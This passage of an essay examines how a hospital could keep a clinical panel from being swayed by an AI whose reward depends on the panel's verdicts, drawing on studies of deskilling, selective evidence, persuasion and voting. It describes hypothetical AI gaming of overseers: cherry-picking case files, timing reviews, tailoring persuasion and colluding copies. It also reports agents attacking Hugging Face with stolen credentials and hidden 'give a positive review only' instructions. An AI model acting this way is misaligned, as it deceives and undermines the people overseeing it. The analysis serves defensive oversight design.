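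The effects of training can also spread beyond the people who receive it. By 2005, judges who had taken the course had written the lead opinion in 28,720 appeal cases, and later appeal decisions had cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. Law students also read those opinions. If a medical school uses a panel's past verdicts as examples, a lenient standard could spread to its students in the same way.

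A course that moderately changes how each panel member votes can have a larger effect on the majority decision. Suppose nine clinicians vote independently on a borderline patient, and each has a 42 percent chance of saying yes. The panel then approves the patient 31 percent of the time. If a course raises each clinician's chance to 58 percent, an increase of 16 points, the panel approves the patient 69 percent of the time. If only four of the nine have taken the course, the panel still approves the patient 48 percent of the time.

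The judges already had years of legal training and experience when they attended. Medical students have less training and experience to weigh against what they are taught, so an AI that supplied their teaching material might influence them more, though this is a guess based on the judges' case.

### Losing skill to AI assistance

AI can also change experts by doing part of their work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial where such a tool raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

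In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and other researchers in Poland reported that doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI became routine at their centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors at four centres, according to The Decoder. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the rate dropped for most of them, the researchers told GI & Hepatology News in an interview carried by The Hospitalist. Romańczyk speculated that overreliance on AI was partly to blame, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune.

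The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors. Sánchez calls the result a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between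 patients, the rates before and after the period with AI were not significantly different. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate hardly changed, at 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward.

Both results could be right, because the Polish researchers measured unaided work during a period when the same doctors were using AI for other patients, and the Norwegians measured it after taking the AI away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But three of their less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and all seven were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

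A similar loss of skill on a panel that decides who has recovered would favour the AI, because clinicians who miss signs of illness declare more sick patients well. In the earlier example of 100 patients, an honest panel rejected 32 of the 40 who were still ill and wrongly approved 8. If the panel's detection rate fell by about a fifth, as the Polish doctors' did, it would reject only about 26 of the 40 and approve 14. Without the AI persuading anyone, its score would rise from 62 to about 68, and the chance that an approved patient had really recovered would fall from 87 to 79 percent.

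### AI's share of what experts read

Experts keep learning from what their profession publishes, and AI now helps write a good deal of it. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites one estimate that AI had modified 17.5 percent of computer science preprints and 5 percent of mathematics preprints in 2024. Another study estimated that AI had modified at least 13.5 percent of that year's abstracts in PubMed, a large index of medical research.

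Researchers also use AI in peer review, where they judge each other's papers before publication. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites estimates that, at AI conferences, AI wrote 6.5 to 16.9 percent of review text, and about 20 percent of reviews in some venues. The company Pangram Labs estimated that AI wrote the entire text of about 21 percent of the official reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, though *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this analysis had not been peer reviewed. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that its method mainly detects reviews that people barely edited, so it probably understates how many reviewers used AI.

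Some conferences now invite this openly. The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which authors and conference reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about research. Experts who find an AI's criticism better than their colleagues' have good reason to learn from it, which would also help the AI shape their later judgments if it had a stake in them.

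There is evidence that AI help has affected reviewers' verdicts. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* cites a 2025 study by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues which found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. This doesn't show that any AI was trying to get papers accepted, since an assistant that merely wrote more politely than a tired reviewer might have the same effect. The paper also cites research on instructions hidden in manuscripts, such as "give a positive review only", but these are meant to sway the verdicts of AI reviewers rather than human experts. None of the measurements above tests whether an AI chose its words to change what experts would later decide.

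AI may also reduce the range of words experts have available. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* reviews research finding that AI-written text tends to use a more limited vocabulary than human writing. Clinicians who learned from such text might come to use one word for patients whom an older textbook would have called recovered, stable or merely coping. Manne's judges adopted the vocabulary they were taught, so a hospital could check whether clinicians' written reasons were starting to resemble the AI's reports. It shouldn't rely on this check for long, because the training's effect on the judges' language faded, while its effect on their votes against the agencies was more stable.

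### Safeguards and what they cost

Medical schools could teach part of the curriculum without AI, and panel members could keep practising without it at regular intervals. The Decoder reports that experts have called for such practice after the Polish study, and for monitoring of doctors' performance. If doctors practise on patients, they will miss some adenomas that they would have found with AI. At the rates in the randomised trial, they would find adenomas in about 14 fewer people per 100 colonoscopies.

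Schools can avoid much of that drawback by using recorded cases. Trainees could also commit to a judgment before they see the AI's, so that the AI can still catch what they missed. Sánchez describes a similar sequence, though nobody has shown that it improves patients' outcomes. Warning doctors about AI's faults is easier, but in one trial he reviews, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice on the cases in front of them.

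The Norwegian result suggests that a hospital could also have new panel members work without AI for a time before they join. Nobody yet knows how long that should be. Unaided practice also protects only skill, since a clinician who has learned a lenient standard for recovery will still apply it without AI.

Protecting the standard itself requires more than one source of teaching. If panel members come from several schools that write their own courses, an AI that shapes one school's teaching does not reach everyone, and disagreements between graduates can reveal that something has changed. The hospital will then have more split votes, some of them only because one school is worse. The schools also have to be independent in practice, since graduates who learned from the same papers may share the same mistakes. An interested party can also select from this variety, as in Holman and Bruner's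 simulation. An AI could give the most help to whichever school was already the most lenient, so someone other than the AI has to decide how to divide data and funding among the schools.

The last safeguard is to use teaching material that the AI did not supply. A ban on all AI-written text would be very hard to enforce. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' rules on AI have not produced reliable disclosure or curbed AI-assisted writing. It also describes an AI system that ran experiments on its own and wrote a paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop.

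Labels would help readers, but they may not change much. The Washington Post reported in January 1980 that big corporations were paying for the judges' seminars, and the seminars still had more applicants than places for most of the decade.

Who chooses the cases matters more than who writes the sentences. An independent school could draw patients at random from the programme's complete records, including those who relapsed or dropped out, and send its own clinicians to examine them. That takes time and money. A complete ban on the AI's contributions would also lose knowledge, since an AI that has followed thousands of patients may have noticed an early sign of relapse that no textbook mentions. The school could teach such a finding after other researchers had confirmed it on patients the AI had not treated.

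### When teaching counts as influence

A sceptic could reply that these safeguards protect something that doesn't exist, because all education shapes judgment and no expert is uninfluenced. If influence is enough for capture, every panel was captured before the AI arrived. Judges were not neutral before they took Manne's course. They had learned law from professors with views of their own, at a time when theories of sentencing stressed retribution or rehabilitation, and the economists taught them to think about deterrence instead. Clinicians, too, learned from someone whether tiredness after an illness is a symptom or just part of life.

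No training is neutral, but a designer can check whether anyone chose the teaching for its effect on the experts' verdicts. One way is to ask whether the teacher would have taught the same thing if it had pushed verdicts the other way. A professor who teaches what the evidence supports passes this test, even if she changes many minds. An AI fails it if it keeps the teaching cases that lead to more yes votes and drops the others, even if every case is accurate. An AI could do this without planning to if its training rewarded yes votes.

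The lecturers on Manne's course would presumably have taught the same economics whatever the judges did with it, but the corporations that funded the course might not have paid for it. By paying, they helped decide which sincere teachers the judges heard. The makers of heart drugs influenced cardiology in a similar way when they funded researchers whose methods already suited them. A designer therefore has to ask whether whoever supplied the money, the data or the hospital placements, as well as the teacher, would have done the same however the trainees used what they learned.

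An AI is easier to test in this way than a donor. The designer can make a copy of the AI whose score does not depend on the panel, have both versions choose teaching cases from the same records, and ask outside clinicians to compare the two sets without knowing which is which. If the original consistently chooses more cases that make borderline patients look well, its stake in the panel's judgments is probably affecting its choices. If the two sets match, that is weaker evidence that the stake has no effect, because the copy may have kept habits from the training it shared with the original.

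Whether someone chose the experts' training for its effect on their verdicts does not settle whether those verdicts are correct. The Polish doctors may have lost skill without anyone wanting them to, and teaching chosen for its effect can still be true. A patients' group might pay for a course on chronic pain because it wants clinicians to stop declaring people recovered too early, and the clinicians might judge better afterwards. A hospital can reasonably accept such a course if its clinicians also learn from people who gain nothing from a stricter panel.

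## Controlling what the panel sees and what it reveals

Even well-trained clinicians with no ties to an interested party have to judge patients from the information they receive. In the treatment programme, most of that information comes from the AI's case files, and the hospital may also ask for the AI's opinion. A designer can limit what the AI tells the clinicians, what it learns about them, or both. A sealed panel is one that is cut off from the AI in either way while it judges.

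### Misleading people with true results

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies met to decide how to respond to growing evidence that smoking causes cancer, and chose to fight it with other science. The next year, a committee they funded sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that highlighted research favourable to tobacco. It is hard to say how much this delayed action on smoking, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies also gave money to politicians. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to test whether selecting evidence is enough to mislead people.

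As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, scientists compare two treatments and update their beliefs using their own and their colleagues' results. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but at the start nobody knows whether B is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it on some patients. Policymakers run no trials. They start out leaning towards A and update their beliefs in the same way, using the results of the scientists they listen to. A propagandist who wants A to win sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

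Every result the propagandist sent was genuine, and the scientists were unaffected. Yet under many settings, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. The policymakers updated correctly on each result, but they treated the results as a fair sample when the propagandist had selected them. They could also count a result twice if it came from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist still misled the policymakers, though less effectively.

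The propagandist relies on small trials in which the better treatment does worse by chance. If B works 55 percent of the time, it will fail with more than half the patients in about 26 percent of ten-patient trials, 13 percent of hundred-patient trials and fewer than 0.1 percent of thousand-patient trials. Large trials left the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Policymakers also did better when the gap between the treatments was wide, and when they heard from more scientists directly. But if each policymaker still listened to the same number of scientists, adding scientists to the field often made policymakers do worse, because it produced more misleading results for the propagandist to share.

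In another version, the propagandist ran honest trials of B and hid those with unwelcome results. This worked best when each trial was as small as possible. With 1,000 trials of one patient each, the propagandist could publish about 450 failures and no successes.

### Choosing what goes in the case file

An AI that prepares case files could mislead a panel in the same way. Suppose a patient has taken a weekly walking test for 20 weeks, passing ten and failing ten. Recovered patients pass 70 percent of these tests, and patients who are still ill pass 50 percent. As in the earlier example, 60 percent of all patients have recovered. The file has room for ten results, and the AI includes eight passes and two failures.

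The odds of recovery start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each pass multiplies them by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the clinicians take the ten tests as typical, they arrive at odds of 1.5 × 1.4⁸ × 0.6², or about 8, which is a probability of 89 percent. With the full record, they would have arrived at 1.5 × 1.4¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.26, which is 21 percent.

| What the clinicians see | Probability of recovery they arrive at |
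|---|---|
| No tests | 60% |
| All 20 tests | 21% |
| The AI's ten tests, taken as typical | 89% |
| The AI's ten tests, plus ten drawn at random (five passes) | 77% |
| Only the ten drawn at random | 39% |
| The AI's ten tests, by clinicians who know how it chose them | 63% |

If clinicians know that the AI shows eight passes and two failures whenever it can, their distrust protects them, but they learn very little from the file. The AI could assemble the same one for 87 percent of patients who are still ill. Adding a random sample doesn't help much if the clinicians still take the AI's tests at face value, so the hospital should replace the AI's selection with one.

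Someone other than the AI could pick the test dates at random after the 20 weeks are over. If the hospital fixed the dates in advance, the AI could adjust a patient's doses so that the patient felt well on those days. The AI also shouldn't decide how often to test, since many short tests give it more to choose from than a few long ones.

A rule that every file must give both sides would be a poor substitute. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who reported one result in favour of each treatment every round, much as American broadcasting rules required balance on controversial topics until 1987. The policymakers took longer to accept the better treatment, even though the journalist was not trying to mislead them. Likewise, if a patient has failed 18 tests out of 20, a file with one pass and one failure makes a clear case look close.

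### When the AI gives its own opinion

The hospital might also show clinicians the AI's view on whether a patient has recovered. Radiologists already receive advice like this. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

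Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. This comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The experiment also measured their response to a product that did not exist, and a hospital would probably stop using a real one that was wrong so often.

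*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave better protection against wrong AI advice. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Specialists on a panel might therefore resist wrong advice fairly well, although they have less to check it against when judging a borderline recovery than when reading a scan.

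Having an AI explain its reasoning may not make it safer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer from a language model often did no better, or did worse, on their second attempt at a diagnosis. Showing them the model's reasoning on a third attempt did not reduce this effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

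None of these systems gained anything from the doctors' answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested a setup closer to a deference clause, because they used people's judgments to score the model that had advised those same people. They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or reject them.

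Without suggestions, the majority chose 40 percent of the labels that the model, GPT-4, would have suggested. With suggestions, it chose 81 to 87 percent of them, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, even though the model had not changed.

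A hospital could easily miss this effect. With suggestions, the workers reported more confidence, took no less time, and did about as well on questions that checked their basic understanding. They also agreed with each other more. All five workers chose only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, but 38 percent when the screen had already highlighted its choices. A hospital that treated agreement among its clinicians as a sign of reliability would be most reassured when the AI had influenced them most. Schroeder and colleagues point out that online workers may be especially easy to influence and that experts might do better. Some of the suggestions may also have improved the labels.

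### Investigators who depend on AI

Even people hired for their independence can come to depend on AI for information. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

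The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the researchers to check thoroughly. The researchers believed a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

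The researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found no case in which the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They also said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. A panel that receives too much material must likewise either ignore most of it or ask an AI to summarise it, which gives an AI another way to influence the panel.

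### How persuasive an AI can be in conversation

If clinicians can ask the AI questions, it can also argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

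The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still did not catch up. They tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to writing messages as short as a person's, at a person's speed. With those limits, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

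The people in these conversations were survey participants, not experts judging their own subject. The AI's advantage was slightly smaller among those who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Fading would protect a clinician's long-term standard if the AI spoke to them only once, but not a vote they cast the same afternoon, or a clinician who talked to the AI every week.

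A hospital could limit how much the AI writes and how fast it replies, but these results suggest that it would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater. A warning may help if it discloses that the AI intends to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labeling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces its effect, even when its claims are mostly accurate. So a label on the case file should say that the AI's score rises if the panel says yes, not just that an AI wrote the file.

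### Can an AI inform without manipulating?

A designer would like to tell the AI to inform the clinicians but not manipulate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as trying to achieve a goal by influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with persuading them by honest, rational argument. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

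A 2026 essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that we probably can't define manipulation precisely enough to build the definition into an AI. The essay claims that people feel manipulated when they trace their actions to someone else's will instead of their own. But everything a person wants has earlier causes, so this distinction means less the better an AI can predict that person. People also tend to call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they like it.

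The essay then considers several repairs. One is to penalise an AI for moving people away from what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information can change what people want, so the penalty would give the AI a reason to withhold it. Another is to compare people's conclusions with those they would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. The essay presents this as more promising but offers no way to train an AI to aim at it. A designer could also let people decide which conversations are good for them, but an AI could gradually change how they decide.

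Perhaps the most natural proposal is an AI that gives people relevant information but doesn't care what they conclude. The essay objects that nobody can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices confusion and looks for a better explanation, and so tries to change what her student believes.

This objection is weaker for a panel, because an AI can aim for clinicians to understand a file without aiming for them to approve the patient. The hospital could have a separate AI write the files and make sure its score does not depend on the verdict. After the clinicians read a file, an examiner could ask them factual questions, such as how many tests the patient failed and whether any drug might be hiding pain, and the AI would score well if they answered correctly. It would probably learn to write for the examiner's questions, so the examiner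 should vary them. If it were a copy of the AI that treats the patients, it might also share that AI's habits, even though its score did not depend on the verdict.

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who both write about AI alignment, debated online whether one AI could protect people from manipulation by another. Dai imagined an attacker who has an AI talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for a very long time. The conversation would seem like an ordinary one about philosophy, but the AI would choose every message to lead him towards one ideology. Dai asked how a protective AI could distinguish this from an honest conversation. It could flag anything the other person would not normally say, but then it would also flag a friend who had sincerely changed his mind. The filters' standards for what was normal would then affect what people could discuss, and so how their moral views developed.

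Christiano answered that the protective AI should judge messages by their likely effects instead of guessing at motives. If an attacker writes several plausible messages and sends the most persuasive, a defender that is equally capable can predict the same effect. After a few messages it should notice that the errors keep pushing in one direction. He conceded that nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that would show what counts as an error. The defender also cannot see the messages the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell whether a message is suspiciously persuasive or whether honest reasoning leads that way. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something other people know and the defender doesn't. Clinicians are often in that position, since the AI has watched the patient for months.

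A hospital has an advantage over Christiano's defender because it runs the AI and can save the rejected drafts. Suppose the AI writes ten versions of a case summary, and the chance of approval varies evenly from 30 to 50 percent between versions. A version picked at random would win approval 40 percent of the time on average, and the most persuasive of the ten about 48 percent. The hospital can remove the AI's gain from choosing the most persuasive version by picking one at random itself or giving all ten to a reviewer. This doesn't help if training has already made every version too favourable.

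### Sealing what comes in

Nobody can yet specify manipulation well enough to forbid it, so a designer may prefer to have each clinician examine the patient and record a verdict before seeing the AI's opinion. That opinion can still sway the final verdict. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but roughly as many did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

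The hospital could therefore let clinicians change their first verdict only if they name a specific fact that they had missed and can check. Even if it allows other changes, the hospital would have a record of how often clinicians move towards the AI's view after reading its file, and whether they nearly always move towards yes.

The order in which the panel sees cases can also affect its judgments. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when AI sorts scans by how likely they are to show cancer, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan. An AI that scheduled several very ill patients before a borderline one might make the borderline patient look well. Randomizing the order would prevent this and take almost no effort.

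The panel also needs some evidence that the AI never handled. Its own investigators could visit patients at home without notice, talk to their families and read the original laboratory results. The hospital should keep the number of cases small enough for the investigators to do this themselves. Otherwise, like the researchers at OpenAI, they will have independent access to the material but not enough time to read it.

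The hospital could also give the AI an opponent, either a person or a second AI, that has the same records and looks for reasons to think the patient is still ill. The clinicians would then hear about failed tests that the AI left out. Hackenburg's results suggest that both sides should have the same length limit, or the side that makes more claims may win. But an opponent that argues equally hard in every case could have the same effect as the balanced journalist and make clear recoveries look doubtful. The hospital could reduce this problem by rewarding the opponent only for objections that an investigator confirms, and letting it say nothing when it has none. If the opponent is a copy of the AI, the two might also cooperate, as the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

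### Sealing what goes out

Keeping the members' names secret makes it harder for the AI to tailor a file to a particular clinician. The evidence on how much tailoring helps is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages that matched a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects from personalisation. But the AI would also have months of votes from the same panel members to learn from.

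Secret ballots limit how much the AI can learn about the panel and make bribes harder to enforce. If the AI sees how all nine clinicians voted on 100 patients, it has 900 votes to learn from, and can work out that one clinician dislikes long files and another worries about sleep. If it sees only the verdicts, it has 100 results and can't tell who was persuaded. The hospital could go further and report only the total number of approvals each month. But then the AI would also struggle to learn which treatments work, unless it had some other measure of patients' health.

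Secrecy also protects careless clinicians. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of the committee's meetings after a five-year delay. Staff had kept transcripts of earlier meetings without most members knowing, so researchers could compare what members said before and after they expected publication.

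In theory, letting others see a panel's deliberations affects its members in two ways. They may prepare more carefully, which economists call discipline. They may also avoid saying anything unusual, to protect their reputations, which is called conformity. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to measure which topics each member discussed and how. They compared newer members with longer-serving ones, on the theory that newer members care more about building a reputation. They found evidence of both effects, and a measure of how much members influenced one another's discussion suggested that discipline mattered more.

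Votes may show the conformity more plainly. The Shadow Open Market Committee (2019), a group of economists who monitor the Federal Reserve, points out that members of the Federal Open Market Committee cast 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013. Presidents of the regional reserve banks cast 72 of them and governors in Washington cast four. The governors may have agreed with the majority more often, so the count does not prove that they hid their views.

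Conformity is probably more harmful on a panel whose members judge patients than it was on the committee. A clinician who thinks the others are too lenient is one of the few people who could notice that the AI has swayed them. If she expects the public to read her objections, she may keep them to herself.

A designer can also choose who sees the panel's work. The clinicians could give written reasons to an independent auditor who knows their names, while the public sees the reasons without names and the AI sees only the verdict. That might preserve some of the discipline without giving the AI more to learn from. But nobody has tested whether people prepare as carefully for one auditor as for the public.

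Delaying the release of a panel's records offers partial protection. *Greater transparency at the Fed*, by Hansen, McMahon and Prat, compared central banks' disclosure policies, which differed widely. At the time, the Bank of England published minutes soon after each meeting but withheld transcripts, and the European Central Bank waited 30 years to release its minutes. If a panel's transcripts were released after five years, most of its clinicians might have left by then, but the transcripts could still teach an AI what persuades clinicians in general.

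### Where sealing fails

A sealed panel may lack facts it needs. Suppose a patient's heart rate looks normal only because of a drug that another doctor prescribed last week. The AI knows this, but a panel that never hears from the AI might declare the patient well. Any channel that lets the AI correct such a mistake also gives it some chance to mislead. The hospital could let clinicians send written questions after they record a first verdict, with a clerk passing on the answers and keeping a copy. Clinicians can only ask about things that occur to them, so the hospital could also require the AI to report certain facts in every case, such as all current drugs, and have investigators check a random sample of these reports.

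Sealing also does little against an AI that can predict what the clinicians will decide, because it doesn't need to contact them or know who is on the panel. It might work out from past verdicts and the clinicians' published research that panels nearly always approve patients who can climb a flight of stairs without stopping. It could then train patients to climb stairs and neglect everything else.

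The AI could also predict when the panel would approve a patient and schedule the review for then. Suppose that on any given day the panel would wrongly approve 20 percent of the patients who are still ill, because some of them happen to be having a good day. If someone else sets the review date, the panel will approve about 8 of 40 such patients. Now suppose the AI can choose among five dates and predict the verdicts perfectly, and that a patient's condition varies independently between dates. The chance that at least one date would lead to approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, so the panel would approve about 27 of the 40. This would happen even if the clinicians were anonymous, examined every patient themselves and read nothing from the AI.

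## Combining the experts' judgments into a verdict

Even if a hospital protects each of its nine clinicians, it still has to combine their opinions into one verdict. The voting rule determines how many clinicians an AI has to sway and how much anyone else can learn from the result.

### What nine votes are worth

The standard argument for asking a panel instead of one expert is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that the members are equally accurate, that each is right more often than not, and that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. If nine clinicians are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 98 percent of the time. But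 if each member is wrong more often than not, the majority is less accurate than a single member. If an AI pushed each clinician's accuracy on some type of patient down to 40 percent, a majority of nine would be right only 27 percent of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

Members of real panels rarely make fully independent errors, because clinicians who trained together and read the same files tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two members' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. If every pair among n members has correlation ρ, the average of their judgments is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine clinicians with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent ones. Recruiting more would hardly help, because the equivalent number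 cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.5.

A shared AI adviser raises the correlation between clinicians' errors. Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, like the clinicians, and each clinician adopts its opinion in some fraction of cases and otherwise judges alone. Apart from coincidence, two clinicians then make the same error only when both have followed the AI, so the correlation is the square of that fraction.

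| Cases in which each clinician follows the AI | Correlation | Equivalent number of independent clinicians | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 98% |
| 25% | 0.06 | 6.0 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.0 | 85% |
| 63% | 0.40 | 2.1 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.5 | 80% |

In every row, each clinician is still right 80 percent of the time, so a hospital that tested them one by one would find nothing wrong. Even an AI that is more accurate than the clinicians can make the verdict less accurate. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and the clinicians followed it in half of cases, each clinician's accuracy would rise to 87.5 percent, but the majority's would fall from 98 to 96 percent. The example overstates the accuracy of unaided panels, whose members already share some errors, and a sufficiently accurate AI would improve the verdict. But an AI with a stake in the verdict would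 also tend to err towards yes.

Voting in turn can have a similar effect without any adviser. Suppose the clinicians announce their votes one after another, and the first two say yes. If the third privately leans towards no but thinks her colleagues' judgment is as good as hers, she should say yes too, because their two signs of recovery outweigh her one doubt. She would have voted yes whatever she privately thought, so the fourth learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position, as is everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade. All nine clinicians vote yes based on two opinions, so the AI has to sway only the first two.

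Collecting all the votes before anyone speaks prevents this. The clinicians can still discuss the patient afterwards and vote again. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) describes research suggesting that people who disagree expect reasons from each other and so look harder for evidence. If the hospital keeps both rounds of votes, it benefits from the discussion and still has a record of what each clinician thought alone.

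### When everyone agrees

When the panel might have been captured, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one.

Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having recovered. Honest clinicians, voting independently, vote yes for 80 percent of recovered patients and 20 percent of the others. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of recovery by four, and each no vote divides them by four. Seven yes votes and two no votes multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, so the probability of recovery is 99.9 percent. If the panel is certain to be honest, nine yes votes give odds of 262,144 to 1.

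Now add a 1 percent chance that the AI has captured the whole panel, which then says yes to everyone. A captured panel never splits seven to two, so that result still means 99.9 percent. For nine yes votes, the calculation changes:

- If the patient has recovered, the chance of nine yes votes is 0.99 × 0.8⁹ + 0.01, or about 0.143.
- If the patient is still ill, it is 0.99 × 0.2⁹ + 0.01, or about 0.010.

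The odds are now only about 14 to 1, or a probability of 93.5 percent. Honest panels are unanimous about only 13 percent of recovered patients, but a captured panel is always unanimous. Nine yes votes therefore raise the chance of capture from 1 percent to 13 percent. If the chance of capture had started at 5 percent, the same vote would leave the probability of recovery at 78 percent. A unanimous yes is stronger evidence of recovery than a vote of seven to two only if the initial chance of capture is below about one in 7,650.

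Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in archaeology, legal evidence, and the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They found that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) gives the example of a police line-up. Memory is unreliable, so if many witnesses all pick the same suspect, it may be more likely that something has contaminated the process than that nobody made a mistake.

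Unanimity is less suspicious when the case is easy. If honest clinicians were right 99 percent of the time about a certain type of patient, they would nearly always agree, and nine yes votes would mean a 98.9 percent chance of recovery even if the risk of capture stayed the same.

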